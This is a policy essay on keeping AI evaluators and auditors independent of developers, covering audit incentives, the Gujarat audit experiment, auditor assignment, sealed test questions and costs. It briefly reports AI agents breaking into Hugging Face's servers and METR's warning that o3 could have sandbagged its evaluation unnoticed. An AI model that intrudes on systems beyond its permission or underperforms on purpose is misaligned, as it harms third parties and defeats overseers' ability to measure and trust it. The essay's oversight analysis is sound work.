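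An auditor who needs a developer's permission has a reason to avoid offending it, even if the developer never asks for changes. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects a harsh report to reduce the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. A harsh report would then cost the auditor an expected $300,000 in the next year alone. Government institutes also test models, so the Federation of American Scientists overstated the case when it wrote in September 2026 that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on developers' own evaluations or on assessors selected by developers. But those institutes also depend on voluntary access.

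A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how access can also depend on individual employees. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

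The three gave different accounts of the reasons:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it.
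- Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

In a joint letter, they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access.

OpenAI rejects this account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information." According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the dismissals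 to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't decide between these accounts. Both could be partly true, because an employee can share information with an auditor for good reasons and still break a legitimate rule. The dispute suggests a weakness in audits generally. If employees don't know what they may tell an auditor, or fear for their jobs, the auditor may receive less information and have no formal refusal to record. The dispute is not evidence that METR softened its findings, which it had published before the dismissals.

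### Staff, computing and contracts

There is less evidence about the remaining routes of influence. People move between developers and the bodies that test them, partly because few others have the necessary skills. For instance, a former Anthropic researcher was briefly director of the US testing centre in April 2026. A tester who hopes to join a developer later may hesitate to criticise it, but a career history alone doesn't show that this happened.

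Evaluators can also depend on a developer for computing power, as they did in the Gemini pilot, which ran on Google's own cloud. An evaluator who relies on free computing would face a similar problem, because the donor could withdraw it without giving a reason.

Contracts can restrict what an evaluator publishes, and FrontierMath is the best-documented case. Confidentiality terms can also prevent others from reviewing an audit, as Staufer and colleagues mention. Readers usually can't tell how common such terms are, because few audit reports describe them.

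### Safety rules as a form of capture

Some critics see safety regulation itself as capture. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose a law for the leading developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

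A large developer could support expensive audit rules because they keep smaller competitors out. A $1 million audit costs 0.01% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $10 million. A large developer could also help write tests that its own models already pass.

Supporters can reply that the plan targets leading developers, so a start-up would not need to buy the audit until it approached the frontier. The plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, a strange request from a company that only wants protection. Other heads of AI companies had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, but companies might agree either because the danger is real or because they would all benefit from slower competition.

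Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to read the proposal carefully, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. It matters more how large a company must be before the rules apply, who chooses the auditors, and who writes the tests. A law that let Anthropic choose its own auditor would be much more vulnerable to capture than one that let an independent body choose. Companies can also capture policy by preventing rules, since a developer with poor results benefits if no developer has to publish results.

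### What each route puts at risk

| Part of the infrastructure | Routes that threaten it | What could happen | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| choice of tests | funding, control of access | abilities that companies advertise get good tests, and embarrassing risks get none | whether the tests cover the known risks |
| default settings | committee seats, staff movement, donated computing | a standard time limit suits one company's agent | whether the ranking changes under other settings |
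| required fields | committee seats | the number of attempts becomes optional | who proposed the change, if the drafts are public |
| release of results | private testing, contract terms, control of access | the public sees one score out of 27 | very little, unless testers register every run before it starts |

Default settings are easy to overlook because changing them looks purely technical. On Terminal-Bench, for example, time limits caused most of the score gap between two scaffolds, and an engineer could justify either short or long limits on technical grounds. If the harness is open, sceptics can rerun the test with different limits, but they can't rerun a test that the developer never disclosed.

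## How public bodies could keep the tools independent

Protecting a public body from developers' influence can leave it more exposed to its government's influence, and vice versa. For example, a body that refuses all company money may end up depending on a single finance ministry.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence for any safeguard comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to get an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already included safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

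These safeguards failed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that a factory could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the state regulator then ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly put 233 of them under new rules:

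1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Half of these back-checks took place within 10 days of the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

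Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so incentives explain the result better than differences between honest and dishonest auditors.

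The experiment tested the four changes only as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories choose their auditors, auditors can still win clients by being known as lenient. Without back-checks, a factory can bribe its auditor. An auditor whose fee is too low can't afford to take the readings.

The AI auditor from the earlier example loses an expected $300,000 by writing a harsh report. If back-checks cover 20% of reports and always expose a false one, the penalty must exceed $300,000/0.2 = $1.5 million for an honest report to be the more profitable choice. If back-checks expose only half of the false reports they cover, the penalty must exceed $3 million. Random assignment and central pay instead remove most of the $300,000 loss.

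Gujarat's regulator included random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in its revised audit scheme of January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. 3ie attributes the decision partly to unusual local conditions. Factories, auditors and officials agreed that the old system had failed, and the regulator had helped with the experiment from the start.

### What may not carry over to AI

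Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, so a large gap between their readings was suspicious. By contrast, two competent AI testers can get different scores because they chose different scaffolds or time limits. A back-check of an AI test therefore has to start from a complete record of the original test and repeat its settings. Back-checking works much better for a benchmark score than for a judgement such as "safe enough to release".

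Paying auditors a bonus for agreeing with the checker could also backfire. An auditor who finds a new way past a model's safeguards might lose the bonus because the checker missed it. It would be better to pay the bonus for results that the checker can reproduce from the auditor's own record.

AI also has far fewer potential auditors than the experiment had. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, and more of them wanted the new contracts than the researchers could use. If only three organisations can audit a leading AI developer and one is excluded because of its ties to the company, the lottery has two candidates, and the developer could build relationships with both. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, which would help but would also shrink the supply of experts.

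Perhaps the biggest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or have its electricity cut off, and the factories presumably cleaned up because they expected penalties. Honest AI audits may change little if nobody has the power to act on them.

### Accountants and credit rating agencies

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit them. In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left that arrangement in place but created a supervisor, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This private non-profit decides who may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted to force companies to change auditors periodically, but the law did not require it.

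Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, often charge the borrowers they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors, that rated the same companies. Their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. This fits the pattern in Gujarat, although the comparison wasn't an experiment.

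A supervisor like the accounting board can punish a bad auditor, but it doesn't change who the auditor's customer is. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. The accounting board is therefore a useful model for disciplining auditors, but only weak evidence that discipline is enough. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

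Supervisors can also relax their own rules. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the accounting board proposed dropping a requirement it adopted in 2024, which would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. Saving money may be a fair reason for the change, but an AI supervisor could reverse its standards just as quickly.

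Buyers or insurers could also pay for AI audits, on the model of investors' fees. This would weaken the developer's influence, but buyers could read the published report without paying. Compulsory fees from developers avoid that problem, but the money has to pass through a pool that developers don't control, to limit their influence.

### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists proposed such a pool in September 2026. Under its plan, Congress would create the Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The plan combines a supervisor like those in accounting with two of the changes from Gujarat, paying auditors centrally and assigning them neutrally.

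The case for private auditors rests partly on two Supreme Court rulings. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judicial deference to federal agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws. *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026) allowed the president to fire a federal trade commissioner over policy, despite a law limiting such removals. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) concludes that *Slaughter* rules out a popular proposal, an independent federal agency for AI. The Federation of American Scientists expects neutral technical oversight by agencies to erode, and wants private auditors to provide that oversight under federal supervision.

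That argument supports private testing, but it also exposes a weakness in the proposal, because a president who can replace the head of the clearinghouse can influence which auditors get accreditation and work. Wilf-Townsend expects private auditors to limit political influence only partly. A president can fire an official by letter, but would find it harder to put pressure on an auditor whose contract the government can end only through a formal process.

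Choosing auditors by public lottery would reduce the risk further. Before each audit, the clearinghouse would publish a numbered list of eligible auditors and name a future source of random numbers that it doesn't control. Anyone could then repeat the draw to check the result. Officials could still manipulate the list, so they should publish a reason for every exclusion.

The fees have a different weakness, because developers can decline to opt in if they expect a bad result, or leave if they get one. If five developers contribute equally, each departure costs the pool 20% of its original income. The common fund proposed in Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* has a similar drawback. The Frontier Model Forum would get it started, and leading developers would be asked to pay into it. A legal duty would be more dependable. In July 2026 Illinois became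 the first US state to require annual independent audits of leading developers' safety practices, as Wilf-Townsend reports.

Accreditation mainly prevents incompetence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says a White House agreement on AI has a giant loophole because it doesn't answer the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is fair. Gujarat's auditors had certificates, so accreditation can't replace checks on auditors' work.

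Singapore already has an accreditation scheme for companies that test generative AI applications. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* offers accredited testers introductions to potential customers and a chance to help shape standards. This is a sensible way to build a small market, but customers can still choose a lenient tester, and the foundation's members include AI companies.

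Neutral assignment also can't fix an audit that examines the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect companies more than people. It gives New York City's narrow audit law for hiring tools as an example. The clearinghouse should therefore set a minimum scope, and auditors should be free to widen it.

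### What an auditor needs for a single test

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testers, addresses a more immediate problem with its AEF-1 standard. A randomly chosen auditor is of little use if the developer allows only three days and a few hundred requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped write the standard, describes two of its main conditions, besides the disclosure of conflicts of interest:

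- Testers need enough access and resources. SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the planned release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards.
- Testers should be able to publish independently of the developer. SecureBio released its own report on GPT-5.5, which it had tested before release.

METR's early test of OpenAI's o3 shows why access matters. Future of Life Institute (2026) quotes METR's warning that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have deliberately performed badly without METR noticing. METR also had limited information about the model, and a lottery would not have helped with either problem.

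The clearinghouse could require every developer in the pool to accept the AEF-1 conditions, so that no auditor would have to bargain for them. On its own, a voluntary standard for testers can't force a developer to grant access, because if one tester insists on good conditions, the developer can hire another who accepts worse ones.

### Who can publish

Auditors should secure the right to publish before they start testing, while they can still turn down the work. A contract could give the developer 30 days to correct facts and point out dangerous details, after which the auditor may publish without permission. Under such a clause, OpenAI could not have delayed Epoch AI's disclosure of who had paid for FrontierMath.

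An evaluator with the right to publish may still choose not to. SecureBio, for example, plans to publish its own reports "when necessary and helpful". *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. A public body could go further and make central payment conditional on publishing at least a summary, including any refusal of access.

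Independent publication would also help people judge a government's claims. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced the company to withdraw them entirely. Wilf-Townsend writes that the public had to weigh the government's undisclosed evidence against the company's self-interested reply. An auditor's report would have given outsiders a third account, though it would not have stopped the order.

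In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman proposes that, as a general rule, accredited testers and the US testing centre should measure what models can do, and elected officials should decide how to respond. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification. The division is useful because several governments can act on the same published finding. It works only if someone outside the government holds the finding, because officials can easily stop their own staff from publishing, as the pause in the centre's public reports showed.

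### Dependence on one government

Software companies and security teams worldwide rely on the CVE list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a unique number. The non-profit MITRE runs it under a contract with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In April 2025 MITRE disclosed that the contract was about to expire with no renewal in place, and CISA extended it by 11 months at the last minute. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the expiring contract at $57.8 million.

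Hours before CISA announced the extension, some CVE board members said they would break away and continue the program through a new CVE Foundation. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) quotes the foundation's "longstanding" concerns about a structure that the US government funds and oversees. Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched a decentralised alternative, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. Having several possible successors was better than having none, but they could have produced conflicting lists.

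The program has since become more secure in several ways:

- In September 2025 CISA published a plan that included a broader advisory board and continued government funding, according to Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Strengthening the CVE Program*, an industry statement.
- CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, cites sources who say that the program appears to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget.
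- DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reports a plan to write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill.
- The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, now supervises 20 of the organisations in the program, including eight that MITRE used to supervise, according to Bada (2026), in *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois*.

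A protected budget line makes an accidental lapse in funding less likely, but the money still comes from one government. Even board members can't see the new contract clearly, according to daily.dev's summary of the story, so they may struggle to judge how secure the funding is. ENISA's larger role does more to spread the work but doesn't replace American funding.

### Who votes on changes

The CVE board also shows how companies can openly help run a public list. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for the 2 September meeting list 24 members. Four work for US government agencies, and at least eight work for technology companies, such as Microsoft and Broadcom, whose products can appear on the list.

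At the meeting, the board discussed records that combined several flaws under one number. It planned a one-week vote on replacing "SHOULD" with "MUST" in the relevant rules. It also planned penalties for organisations that break them, up to removal from the program. A one-word change can matter as much in an AI test record, for example if it makes reporting the number of attempts optional.

Public minutes let outsiders notice such a change, but these minutes appeared five weeks after the meeting and attributed arguments to unnamed "participants". For AI tests, a record of each proposed change should appear before the vote. It should name the person who proposed the change, their employer and their reason, and later add how each member voted. If the change is to a default setting, the maintainers should also rerun a few existing tests and show which companies' models score higher or lower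 as a result.

A cap on developers' votes would prevent them from controlling the board directly. They could still gain influence through consultants or academics whose work they fund, so the cap should cover anyone who gets a substantial share of their income from a developer. If that group is defined too broadly, though, the board may lose most of the people who understand the systems.

### Who holds the secret questions

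Whoever holds a secret test can leak it, show it to a sponsor or refuse to let anyone use it. A government institute may guard the test questions well, but one minister would still control them.

Several institutes can share control by encrypting the questions and splitting the key. Suppose the key is the number 7. The person who sets up the system picks another number at random, say 5, and uses the line:

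f(x) = 7 + 5x

Three institutes receive one point each: f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17 and f(3) = 22. Any two can draw the line through their points and find the key, f(0) = 7. One institute alone cannot work out the key, because a line through a single point can have any value at x = 0. Real systems use the same idea with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides the key completely.

If any two of three institutes can open the stored questions together, no institute can open them alone or block the other two from using them. This arrangement doesn't protect questions in use, so the public body still has to replace those regularly.

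### Who can leave with a copy

Inspect's open licence would let others continue the software if Britain dropped it, and it also limits company control. If a developer hired Inspect's main programmers and they changed a default to suit that developer's models, users could continue from the previous version. If a government ordered an archive to delete a report, copies in other countries would survive. The archives should regularly compare their lists of checksums so that they notice if a record disappears from one of them.

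Test records are easier to split between archives than CVE numbers. Two groups that continued the CVE list separately could give the same number to different flaws. Every Eval Ever gives each run a random identifier, so separate archives can add records without coordinating. A typical identifier of this kind contains 122 random bits. Among n records, the probability that any two share an identifier is about:

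n² / 2^123

For a billion records, this is about one in 10^19. The archives would still need to agree on the schema, or their fields might gradually come to mean different things.

If only one program can read a format, its owner decides in practice what each field means. To help prevent this, a public body could pay two teams to build separate converters from the same written specification, then publish the results of running both on the same 100 logs. Differences between the results would reveal unclear rules as well as bugs. Using two teams costs more and slows down changes, so it makes most sense for the small set of required fields.

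A group that leaves with a copy of the tools gets the code and the public records, but not the staff, the money, the sealed questions or access to unreleased models.

### What it would cost

A small maintenance body could probably run on about $5 million a year. The estimate below combines published prices with assumptions about staff, new questions and overheads.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
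|---|---|---|
| Core team | 12 people at an assumed $250,000 each, including overheads | $3 million |
| Repeating agent tests | 20 agents × 10 benchmarks × 5 runs, at CORE-Bench's $87–412 per run | $87,000–412,000 |
| Repeating other tests | every run in the May 2026 Every Eval Ever database, once | $4,100–368,000 |
| New sealed questions | 5 sets of 1,000, at an assumed $200 per question | $1 million |
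| Storage, security and legal advice | assumed | $500,000 |
| Total | | $4.6–5.3 million |

The total is about half the American testing centre's budget and less than a tenth of the British institute's. Computing makes up at most 15% of the total, and most of the rest pays for people. Arcadia Impact once sought only $50,000 to maintain Inspect Evals, but volunteers had written much of the code.

The cost of agent tests is the least certain part of the estimate. If they cost ten times as much as CORE-Bench, which is plausible for tasks that take many hours, the upper estimate of the total rises to about $9 million. In that case, the team could rerun a random sample instead of everything.

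Audits need separate funding. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, ten limited-assurance audits would cost $3–6 million, and fully repeating 20% of them as back-checks would add $0.6–1.2 million. If ten developers shared the total, each would pay $360,000–720,000 a year. For moderate-assurance audits, each would pay at least $1.2 million.

### A complete design

Suppose three countries set up a joint evaluation office with the following rules.

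| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Core team | 12 public employees, four at an institute in each country; every institute keeps a full copy and can release software |
| Money | five-year commitments, with a quarter from each government and a quarter from foundations; a reserve equal to one year's spending |
| Schema board | 12 votes: three for developers, three for governments, two each for independent testers, researchers, and buyers or civil society groups |
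| Changes | public proposal 30 days before the vote; eight votes to add, remove or weaken a required field |
| Sealed tests | new questions every year; any two institutes can open them |
| Auditors | public lottery among accredited auditors; developers' fees go into a separate pool; 20% of audits get a back-check |
| Publication | the office lists each audit before it starts; the auditor may publish 30 days after sending the developer a draft |

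Neither the three developers on the board nor the three governments can pass a change alone, and each group needs two more votes to block one. Together they have six votes, enough to block any change but not to pass one. The rule also makes bad fields hard to remove once they are in the schema, so the office should start with few required fields and review each one after two years.

With yearly spending of $5 million, each government contributes $1.25 million. If one government withdraws, the reserve can cover its share for four years. Building that reserve over five years adds $1 million a year to the cost.

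**A developer withholds access.** Example Lab is preparing to release Tern 3, and the lottery picks an auditor with a reputation for harsh reports. The company can object to a specific conflict of interest, but it can't ask for another draw just because it dislikes the auditor. It then refuses to provide the model.

The office publishes the refusal and the date. After the release, the auditor buys ordinary access and tests what customers can use. These tests are far weaker than an audit before release, because the auditor can't examine internal models or remove the safety filter. Example Lab's terms of service might also forbid them. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established practices, which would remove that legal risk.

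Refusing an audit may still make financial sense for a developer. Suppose Example Lab expects a bad audit to cost it $20 million in sales. If public buyers who require an audit spend $50 million a year on its products, it loses less by cooperating, but if they spend only $5 million, it loses less by refusing. The office can't change that calculation without the help of a law. Future of Life Institute describes provisions that would let the European Commission demand every level of access that a developer's own employees have.

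If one of the three governments orders its institute to stop publishing, four of the 12 employees stop work and a quarter of the money may disappear. The other two institutes can still open the sealed questions, release software and publish new reports. Because the office lists each audit in advance, readers can see that one is missing even if a secret order prevents the staff from explaining why.

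Some findings need to stay secret for a time, such as a working method for attacking hospitals. The office could allow publication to be delayed for 90 days if two of the three institutes agree, but still require a notice that the finding exists. This rule would prevent one government from hiding an embarrassing result on its own, but it would not prevent two governments from doing so together.

The design is weakest when a developer and its government act together. If a government asked its developers to withhold new models from the other two institutes, as the White House did with the British institute, those institutes couldn't test the models, even though they would have the staff, money, questions and right to publish. They could list the models as untested and wait for their public release. If a developer used a model only internally, they might never get to test it.
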